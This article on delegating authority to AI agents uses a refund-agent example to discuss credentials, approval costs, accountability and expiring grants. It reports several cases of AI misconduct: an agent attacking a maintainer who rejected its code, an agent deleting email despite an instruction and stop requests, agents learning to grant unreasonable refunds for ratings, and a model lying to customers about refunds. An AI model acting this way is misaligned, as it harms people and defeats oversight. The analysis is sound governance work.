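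*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the identity provider with a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. Each grant names the owner, the agent, the permission, and when it starts and ends. In the paper's example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Before each trade, a program on the blockchain checks that Alice owns the agent, that she granted this permission, that the trade falls within the 30 days, and that she has not withdrawn the grant. Trades above $10,000 also wait about 13 minutes, which gives her a chance to withdraw the grant first.

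None of those four checks keeps a running total. If $50,000 is the limit for one trade, as the example's "maximum trade size" suggests, the agent could make any number of such trades during the 30 days.

In both schemes, a valid credential shows who granted which permission, but not whether the agent used it as that person wanted. Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay, beyond any money locked up in advance.

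Both schemes are still designs, though they build on widely used components. South and colleagues argue for their scheme without measuring it. Ramil and colleagues prove that their scheme blocks unauthorised actions under certain assumptions, including that most of the computers running the blockchain follow its rules, and give a worked example. Neither paper measures whether agents with such credentials cause fewer delegation failures.

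### Authority that can only shrink as it is passed on

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that when an agent hands part of its task to another, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. Security engineers call this **attenuation**. The paper suggests enforcing it with tokens based on macaroons, a 2014 design in which anyone who holds a token can add restrictions but nobody can remove them.

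A macaroon protects its restrictions with a chain of codes. The payment system has a secret key k and a function H that turns its inputs into a code nobody can reverse. It gives the refund agent a token with the restriction "up to $200" and the code t₁ = H(k, "up to $200"). To let a second agent pay one customer, the refund agent adds "order 5512 only", computes t₂ = H(t₁, "order 5512 only"), and passes on both restrictions with t₂ but not t₁. The payment system can use k to recompute the chain and confirm that t₂ matches. The second agent can't delete "order 5512 only" and still have a valid token, because that would require t₁, which it never received.

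Zhou and Zhang's survey describes CAPMAS, a recent system that uses such tokens for groups of agents. A language model can help choose how much authority to grant, and the codes then prevent that authority from growing. The codes cannot correct a bad choice, so if the first token grants too much, every token made from it may also be too broad.

Attenuation also does not cap the sub-agents' combined spending. Suppose $150 of the day's $60,000 remains, and two sub-agents both check the balance before each pays $150. Both stayed within their limits, but the retailer has overspent by $150. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step, so that the second agent finds nothing left.

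Retries create a related problem. If the agent sends an $80 refund and gets no reply, the customer may or may not have been paid. Using the same identifier for every attempt lets the payment system recognise a repeat. But the agent may change its plan and issue an $80 voucher instead, which the payment system would treat as a new request. A limit per order that counts refunds and vouchers together would catch the duplicate.

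Bucci and colleagues think banning sub-delegation makes systems less secure, because an agent that needs help can still share its own credential or relay the other agent's requests as if they were its own. The log then attributes everything to the first agent, and the helper may gain far more access than it needed. They recommend stating a preference against passing authority on while leaving a proper way to do it. That is sensible for work such as translation. For payments, the retailer can set the payment system to accept requests only from the refund agent. The refund agent could still relay another agent's requests, but the credential would stay in one place.

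An agent that can do a task may still be a poor judge of who else should do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others, with an outside check where the agent does not know enough to choose.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority during a task, but does not yet report experiments. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of a decision passes to a sub-agent, and a trained network lowers α as risk rises. Sun also divides responsibility along a chain of two agents, giving α₁(1 − α₂) to the first and α₁α₂ to the second. These shares add up to α₁, not to one as the paper states. With α₁ = 0.8 and α₂ = 0.5, each agent gets 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 presumably belongs to whoever delegated first.

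### When asking a person pays for itself

The retailer gains from having a person approve a refund if the loss that the review can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of one review. Suppose p is 0.02, d is 0.6, and c is $1.50, which covers a minute of staff time and the annoyance of keeping a customer waiting. Review is then worth its cost when L exceeds 1.50 / (0.02 × 0.6), or $125. Reviewing all 1,200 refunds would cost $1,800 a day and, at an average loss of $40 per uncaught error, prevent only $576 in losses.

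If tired reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the threshold rises to $375. The agent cannot pay more than $200, so reviewing any of its refunds would cost more than it saves. Suppose 150 refunds a day exceed $125, averaging $160, and reviewing them costs $225. Alert reviewers would prevent $288 in losses a day, but tired reviewers would prevent only $96.

These figures are illustrative, and small changes in them move the threshold. If the agent were wrong in only 1% of cases, the threshold would be $250 even with alert reviewers. Reviewers also refuse some refunds that customers are owed. If they refused 1% of valid refunds, and each refusal cost $20 in lost goodwill, the original threshold would rise from $125 to about $141.

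The formula suggests choosing cases by risk as well as by size. If 10% of refunds on a customer's second claim in a month are wrong, approval saves more than it costs for refunds above $25 with alert reviewers and above $75 with tired ones. The loss can also differ greatly from the amount shown on the screen. If the retailer can recover half of its wrong payments, L is half the refund. An email that reveals another customer's address costs nothing to send but might cost $5,000 to put right, and part of that loss falls on the customer. Reviewing emails would therefore save more than it costs even if only one in a thousand contained this error (0.001 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $3).

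### Approval fatigue

Whether approval is worth having depends heavily on d, which tends to fall as requests pile up. The best evidence on how reviewers change over time comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

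Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this, but they did not measure code quality, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone, but the same pattern could appear if the agents had improved. The rise in approval of agents' code tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the passage of time, which is some evidence for habit.

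*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, but the result gives little reason to think warnings would help.

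Many approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run. The study covers only reports of damage, so it cannot show how often approval works.

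None of these three studies measured d. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed 39% of hidden faults, came closer. If refund reviewers did as well, the threshold would be about $192, just below the agent's limit, but a reviewer on their hundredth refund of the day may do worse.

An agent that asks for approval too rarely can let through a bad refund that a person might have stopped, but each request costs $1.50, and too many make the reviewer less likely to catch the errors that matter. Frequent requests can even lead to no review at all, through what Bucci and colleagues call "authority creep": a cautious user grants request after request, stops reading them, and finally gives the agent broad permission to end the interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a retailer should not treat it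 as proof that the agent deserves more freedom.

For most refunds, asking for approval too often is a bigger danger than asking too rarely, because hard limits already cap the loss. The agent has more reason to ask when an action is irreversible and no software limit can contain it, such as sending an unusual email to a customer who is suing the company. The retailer should save its reviewers' attention for those actions.

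An agent's request for approval should describe the effect of the action so that the user can judge it more easily. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests adding whether the user could undo the action: "Pay $180 on a second claim this month, goods not yet returned, reversible until 6 p.m." One approval can cover several related steps if its limits are clear, but approval for refunds after one storm should not carry over to the next.

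*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes letting routine cases through and requiring more effort on uncertain ones, for example by making the reviewer write a reason. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. The retailer can estimate d by planting wrong refunds among the real requests. If reviewers catch 4 out of 20, d is about 20%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be 10% or 40%, so the retailer should plant more before changing the threshold.

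## Naming the people who answer for an agent

The retailer's grant sets limits on money, data and time, but it does not yet name anyone to answer for the refund agent. The simplest remedy is to name one person as its owner. Other proposals divide the duties among developer, deployer and user, list agents and their owners in a register, or assign responsibility by statute. All four can identify a responsible party, but holding that party to account is fair only if they can see what the agent does, change how it works and stop it.

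### One owner for each agent

Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* asks companies to make a named owner accountable for each agent's behaviour as well as its benefits. A colleague who spots odd payments then knows whom to call, and the owner cannot assume that somebody else is checking.

Suppose the retailer names its customer-service manager to answer for the agent. The manager then needs to see individual refunds as well as weekly totals, see any test results, and be told of changes to the model. The manager also needs the power to tighten the limits and review triggers, and to switch the agent off without asking anyone first. If the finance department sets the $200 limit and only the software team can disable the agent's credential, the manager has little control over the agent.

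A delay in stopping the agent can be expensive. An agent that handles 1,200 cases a day, around the clock, handles 50 an hour. If a fault makes it pay the full $200 every time, it pays out $10,000 an hour. If the manager needs four hours to reach the software team, the loss would be $40,000, still below the $60,000 daily limit that would stop the payments. The owner also needs a deputy with the same powers to cover the nights, when the manager is off work.

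### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post about the results, reports that 29 experts responded. Of these, 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed, a total of 21 people (72%). Five disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three were neutral.

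Many in the majority worried that people would use agents as an excuse. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to obscure their own responsibility. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them, and someone profits from their decisions.

Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that responsible governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, would not treat them that way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

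The two sides may disagree less than the vote suggests, because "autonomous" has two meanings. An essay on AIhub contrasts Kant's meaning, the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, with the engineer's, working without real-time human direction. The retailer can treat its agent as autonomous in the engineer's sense, testing and limiting its decisions as it would a new clerk's, and still hold a person to account for them. Marwala and Chesterman could probably both accept that. The 72% also measures only opinion about a prediction, so it does not show how any company's governance has performed.

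The article that accompanied the vote made recommendations that are harder to reconcile. It recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system instead of the agent, so that responsibility also reaches the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided its scope. SmarterArticles notes that naming a person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility, and that a court, regulator or newspaper will look for the named person first.

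The two recommendations fit together if the named person is accountable without being solely responsible. The customer-service manager would have to explain a wrong refund to the board, find out how it happened and arrange the repair. The manager would still share responsibility with whoever set the limit or changed the model. But this depends on the board distinguishing accountability from sole responsibility, which it may not do if it wants to dismiss someone.

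### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as the front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

Two of Elish's cases are famous accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was shut. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on these mistakes and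 paid too little attention to the systems that had put people in that position.

A company can create a moral crumple zone just by adding an approval step. If the retailer asks one employee to approve all 1,200 refunds in an eight-hour shift, the employee has 24 seconds for each. The log will list the employee's name beside every wrong refund, but not the fact that the employee had no time to open the returns record.

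The term describes a tendency, and it doesn't excuse everyone close to a failure. An employee who had the full record and ten minutes to review it, but still approved a refund for goods that were never returned, deserves some of the blame.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used in their jobs. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each had used a system for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers compared who made each decision, who could change it, and who had to explain it afterwards.

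The six doctors kept both the decision and the accountability. Software might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but a radiologist made the final decision. The doctors wanted better information, such as a warning that the scan's quality had made the software less reliable.

The five finance workers were in a much more awkward position, because they had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved or refused their loans. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologize. Two branch managers had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they could do little to add it or change the result.

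Lee and colleagues call this an **accountability-authority asymmetry**, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI system now partly or fully decides. (DeBardeleben uses a similar term, accountability asymmetry, for agents that have nothing to lose.) The finance workers wanted reasons they could give a customer, including what the customer could change to get a different answer.

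In the five management cases, AI systems allocated shifts and resources or recommended a course of action, and staff were expected to comply. A recruiting director could reject a recommendation, but said doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending." At the fast-food workers' job, someone came in to check whether they were following the scheduling system. The workers objected more to patterns, such as one colleague always getting the same station, than to single assignments.

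SmarterArticles describes a longer field study with a similar result. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years, and found that companies expected them to defend AI decisions they had not made. Having to defend these decisions tended to push workers into accepting them if the workers were no longer learning anything from the people they spoke to.

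The interview study has important limits. Its sample is small, and Lee and colleagues chose the three fields for their contrast. Each role came almost entirely from one field, so the finance workers' frustration may come from something about banking rather than the AI's position. The researchers did not interview customers, designers or the executives who chose the systems. The workers also mostly described difficult conversations and lost control, which are milder than taking the blame for an accident.

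Most of these systems were also not agents in the sense used here. An underwriting system that returns "refused" does not plan or use tools, and the study's definition included software that follows fixed rules. The interviews are also older than the paper, since the researchers published a design exercise from the same sessions in 2024. The study is good evidence that some workers answer for decisions they cannot change, but it does not show how common this is or whether today's agents have made it worse.

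### Whether authority solves the problem

Someone who favours named owners could reply that the finance workers were the wrong people to name, and that naming an owner works if that person also has authority. The doctors support this, since they had both responsibility and authority and did not complain of answering for someone else's decision. So does the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which being responsible for safety helped reliably only when it came with power to change the whole program. That experiment tested AI agents, though, and employees may react differently.

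An owner with formal authority may still have little control in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist that an AI system has ranked. The recruiter can choose anyone on the list but never sees the applicants the system left out. The refund agent's owner would have the same problem if the agent wrote the weekly report and decided which cases to mention. An owner therefore needs to see some cases the agent did not choose, such as a random sample of refunds from the payment system.

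An owner's skill can also fade. Passi (2026) argues in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents impedes effective oversight, and that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities oversight requires. This is a position paper that argues from earlier research and does not test owners directly, but the concern is reasonable for the retailer. A successor who has only read the agent's reports may miss a bad refund that a manager who settled refunds for ten years would probably spot. Settling a few dozen cases by hand each month would help the owner preserve the skill.

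The recruiting director's remark points to a further problem. An owner who stops the agent leaves customers waiting, so the harm from a false alarm is easy to see. The wrong refunds that a stop prevents are harder to see because they never happen. If the retailer criticises the manager for every unnecessary stop, the manager will learn to delay stopping the agent.

The retailer can test an owner's authority with a drill. Without warning the software team, it asks the manager to stop the agent, find out why it paid a particular refund, and lower the limit to $100. The manager has real authority if this takes ten minutes, but if it takes four hours and three emails to other departments, the retailer has named the wrong person or given that person too little power.

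Even an owner with full authority inside the retailer can answer for only some failures, such as accepting a new model version without testing it. The owner can hardly answer for a defect that only the developer could have found.

### Dividing the duties

The next proposal is to give the developer, the deployer and the user separate duties. A fair division would follow what each can control.

| Party | Answers for | Must be able to see | Must be able to change | Must be able to stop |
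|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model and agent software behave, and warning of changes | Reports of failures from deployers | The model or the agent software | The release of a faulty version |
| Deployer | Access, limits, instructions and supervision | Logs, test results and notice of new versions | Permissions, instructions and review triggers | The agent, at any time |
| User | The task and the facts supplied with it | What the agent may do with the task, and what it did | The task | That task |

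Suppose a new version of the model starts promising customers free replacements for life. The developer should have told the retailer about the change. The retailer should have tested the new version on old cases before letting it write to customers. The employee who assigns the day's cases should report any strange promise they see, but has no duty to find defects in the model.

The retailer can only do its part if the developer cooperates. Enterprise AI World recommends contracts that make clear what to expect from suppliers when an agent causes harm. A useful contract would also require the developer to give notice of changes and keep the old version available for, say, 30 days, so that the retailer can test the new one. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, and standard terms often make the user responsible for whatever the agent produces.

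Dividing the duties also means that customers could be sent from one company to another. The retailer should therefore answer to its own customers whatever the cause, and settle with the developer separately. This is another reason to name an owner, because somebody has to receive the complaint before anyone can work out whose duty failed.

Singapore has issued official guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The digital ministry's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (22 January 2026), says the framework recommends technical and non-technical measures. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps for organisations: assessing the risks and limiting agents' powers, ensuring human accountability at critical points, applying technical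 controls throughout an agent's life, and promoting responsibility among end users through transparency and training.

The last step is fairer to users than simply declaring them responsible, because organisations are expected to inform and train them first. But training only helps users see what the agent is doing. The finance workers in the interview study would have gained little from a course on the loan system, because they still could not have corrected its decisions. Because the framework is guidance, an organisation does not break a law by ignoring it and naming an owner who has no real power.

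### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The code offered a small improvement in speed, but Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* while the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it. He said that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set aside the agent's task for beginners to learn on. About a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. He could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack, and he had no owner he could ask to correct or remove the post.

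The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous. According to The Shamblog, Shambaugh's site, the operator described the project as a kind of social experiment. The agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages, and gave it very little day-to-day guidance.

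The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator denied starting the attack or reading it before publication. Their instructions to the agent had included "Respond how you want." They apologised to Shambaugh but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

If this account is true, the attack was a delegation failure. The agent had permission to publish on its blog, but a request to fix bugs and write about the work does not reasonably include attacking a volunteer who turns the work down. The mandate is less clear than in the PocketOS case because "respond how you want" is a broad instruction. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent did what its principal wanted, and the post was one person harassing another through software. Whether the operator ordered it makes a large difference to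 how much blame they deserve, but the only evidence on that question comes from the operator. Shambaugh thought the distinction made little difference, since in either case the agent was willing to carry out the attack and nobody could trace the person behind it.

Naming the operator would have been fair. They could read everything the agent published, edit the file that described its personality, and switch it off, so they had all the control that the finance workers lacked. GitHub's terms of service already made anyone who set up an automated account there responsible for its actions, and GitHub was where the agent submitted its code. But that rule was little use to Shambaugh, who did not know who the operator was.

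### What a register could add

A register of agents would address that problem by recording who is responsible for each one. Inside a company, the register could list every agent with its owner, deputy, current grant and the people able to stop it. The company can enforce this by refusing to issue credentials to an agent that has no entry. It should also suspend an entry when the owner leaves, or the register will soon list many owners who no longer work there.

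It makes more sense to register each credential and the person who answers for its use than to list every run. Listing runs would be impractical because some employees have several agents working in parallel, and those agents start others. The person registered for a credential needs to see which agents are using it and be able to cancel it. Otherwise, a colleague could connect a new agent to an old credential, and the register would name someone who didn't know the agent existed.

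A public register would be more useful to outsiders like Shambaugh. The blockchain scheme by Ramil and colleagues would work as one, because it publicly records which owner granted which permission to which agent. Another option is to copy car number plates, which anyone can read, while an authority holds the keeper's name and releases it only for good reason. GitHub could similarly display a number for each agent and keep the operator's identity private unless someone made a serious complaint. This would protect people who contribute to software under a pseudonym and do no harm.

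Registration would be easy to avoid if it were voluntary. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install on their own machine. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's later post, the operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent did. No model provider could have registered it accurately. GitHub and the blog's host were better placed, because the agent needed an account with them to reach anyone. A register therefore works best if the services that agents depend on refuse unlisted agents.

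Even a perfect register would not have prevented the attack, because a register doesn't limit what an agent may publish. But it might have made the operator more careful. An operator who expects the victim to learn their name has a good reason to read the blog post, and a stronger reason to switch the agent off before six days have passed.

### Moving responsibility by statute

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for a self-driving car. Before such a car can use the roads under the Act, the government must authorise it and a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. This company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", will usually be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. The safety standard must aim for at least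 the level of a careful and competent human driver.

The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, so the company answers for a red light that the car runs. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. For journeys with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator has duties instead.

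This allocation is fair because the company can meet its responsibility by studying how its cars behave and changing the software that drives them. The passenger can do neither, and the law does not expect someone who is allowed to stop watching the road to notice a red light. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and lets the government suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

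The handover is the hardest moment. When the car reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", and the user-in-charge has a set period to take control. Their immunity ends with that period, whether or not they have taken over. A moral crumple zone could reappear here. The pilots of Flight 447 also got control back suddenly, in conditions that the automation could not handle. The Act is meant to prevent this by requiring the car to give a clear, timely warning and to cope safely if the person does not respond. Much will depend on whether the period is long enough for someone who has been reading or answering email.

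There is little evidence yet of how the allocation works in practice. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

Writing the same law for office agents would be difficult. Driving has a familiar human standard, and the government can authorise one driving system for particular roads and conditions. The company responsible for the car also controls most of what determines how it drives. But how a refund agent behaves depends as much on the retailer's policy, its instructions and the access it grants as on the model, so making either the retailer or the developer solely responsible would excuse the other's carelessness.

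A retailer could still borrow the rule about handovers. When the refund agent passes a difficult case to an employee, the grant could state that the employee answers for the decision only after receiving the full record and having time to read it, for example 15 minutes. An employee who received 40 cases at once would then not become responsible for all of them immediately. Until the employee has had that time, the agent would hold the payment and its owner would answer for the delay.

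## Renewing authority for agents that persist and change

The retailer's grant lasts 90 days, during which the refund agent will handle about 108,000 cases. The retailer wrote it knowing only how the agent had behaved until then. By the ninetieth day the agent may have a different model, memories of many past customers and an owner who has moved to another job, but its credential will be the same. A persistent adaptive agent keeps running or remembering across tasks, and its behaviour changes through memory, learning or updates. A grant to such an agent can become unsound even if nobody decides to change anything.

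### How Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. In her account, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway. She sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

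Fortune (2026) wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete her emails. Fortune probably overstates the damage, because one of the commands in Yue's screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep.

Yue had used the same set-up on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its memory, and that it lost her instruction in the process. This was a delegation failure because the agent had permission to delete email but a mandate only to suggest deletions. Only the text the agent was working from had changed; its permission and mandate were the same as before.

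Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Yue's test results remained valid, but they did not apply to the real inbox because the test inbox was too small to fill the agent's memory.

### Why a summary keeps the task and drops the rule

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the agent's software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older messages and continues from the summary. This is called **compaction**. A good summary records the goal, the progress and the next steps. An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is none of these, and the agent can finish the job without it, so the summary may leave it out.

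In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's case 100 times with a different model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted email in 30 sessions, although the user had only told it to continue. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary omitted the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions.

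Rules specific to one company seem to be the most at risk. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, and none broke a rule while the full conversation was available. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, they broke rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Violations of a $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points, but no model became more likely to disclose a customer's social security number, which models tend to refuse to do anyway. The retailer's 30-day rule is like the spending limit because the model's only reason to follow it is that the retailer set it. Chen made the summaries very short, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

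Longer tasks give a similar result. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents software to build under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier made little difference to task performance. An owner who checks only whether the work gets done would therefore not notice that the summaries had omitted rules.

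The remedy is to keep rules outside the text that the software summarizes. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that the software preserves. Wang and colleagues' program, which copies the user's constraints and adds them back after each summary, preserved over 90% of them. Yue's instruction was explicit, but the software did not treat it as durable, as Huang (2026) observes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. For payments, an enforced limit is still safer.

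### Other ways a grant goes stale

An agent can also pick up bad habits from what it does remember. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved steadily until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had come to associate refunds with high ratings. In a separate test, they gave leading models written records of past cases. In more than 60% of new cases, the models chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the company. They never did this without the records. The timing of the change in the simulation means little, because it comes from a single run with ten test questions. But no attacker was involved, and the same thing could happen in any shop that asks customers for ratings.

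Experience with harmless tasks can also make an agent less cautious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store notes from ordinary web tasks and then gave them harmful requests. Agents on Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 23% of these, up from 17%, and agents on GPT-4o carried out 50%, up from 37%. Adding the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. The notes described how to complete tasks but seldom when to decline them. In longer runs, no model returned to its original level of safety. Notes about past refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

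The model itself can change under the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more eager to please. The company began reversing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses its title to describe changes that affect users without public disclosure, including those to safety filters and the model. The retailer cannot avoid the problem by staying with an old version, because, as *AI Assurance* (2026) points out, providers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release.

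Silent changes are hard to prove from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of a hidden change. However, models often answer the same request differently by chance, which could also explain a single failure.

A new model could also make the agent treat customers worse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a vending business simulated by Andon Labs. Inc. reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds in the same company's tests. Both models were competing to make money, so an agent with the retailer's instructions may behave better.

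New tools create similar problems, particularly when the agent makes them. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that a tool can also keep its name while the service behind it changes.

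Sometimes the agent stays the same and its circumstances change. In Shajari's example, a principal tests a trading agent in normal markets, and the agent then faces a severe disruption. Similarly, the refund agent could face a product recall that brings in claims unlike any in its tests.

The manager who signed the grant may have left the company, fallen ill or stopped reading the reports. The payment system will still accept the agent's credential in all three cases. The inattentive manager is the hardest to detect, because they still answer messages and will sign a renewal without reading it.

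### Expiry and re-approval

The simplest safeguard is authority that expires unless someone renews it. Expiry limits how long an undetected problem can last, though it does not detect problems itself. Bucci and colleagues treat it as a practical aid, since authority should end when its justification ends, regardless of the expiry date. They also warn that renewing a credential is different from reconsidering the task. If software automatically replaces an expired credential, nobody has considered whether the agent should still be running.

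Zhang and Zhang would limit each grant of authority by the number of consequential actions instead of days. A grant of 12,000 refunds would last the refund agent ten days at its normal rate, but only two and a half if a fault or a recall quadrupled that rate. Review would therefore come sooner when it matters most.

Another approach is to define in advance which changes require new approval. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change it can survive, which they call a "transition envelope". A change outside the list suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is small. They group the changes to watch for into six overlapping kinds:

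- **Control:** a new model, instruction, skill or lasting memory.
- **Capability:** a new tool, credential or service.
- **Delegation:** a new sub-agent, or a change to an existing one.
- **Phase:** a move to a more consequential step, such as from drafting an email to sending it.
- **Trust:** outside content, such as a web page, that becomes a lasting influence on the agent.
- **Enforcement:** a weaker approval rule, log or other safeguard.

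The list of changes that end a grant has to be neither too strict nor too loose. A grant tied to the agent's exact state would lapse whenever the agent saved a memory, while one tied only to its tools would survive a new model or a move from drafting messages to sending them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent immediately when its model version changes and reinstating it only after it passes a fresh validation, with no waivers for agents in the first two tiers of the paper's scheme.

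These triggers miss any change that nobody reports, but regular tests can reveal some of them. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving a fixed set of requests to successive versions of a system and measuring how often the outcome differs:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, refusing it or referring it to a person. A high D identifies the requests that someone should look at, but it is not necessarily bad, since the new version may be better.

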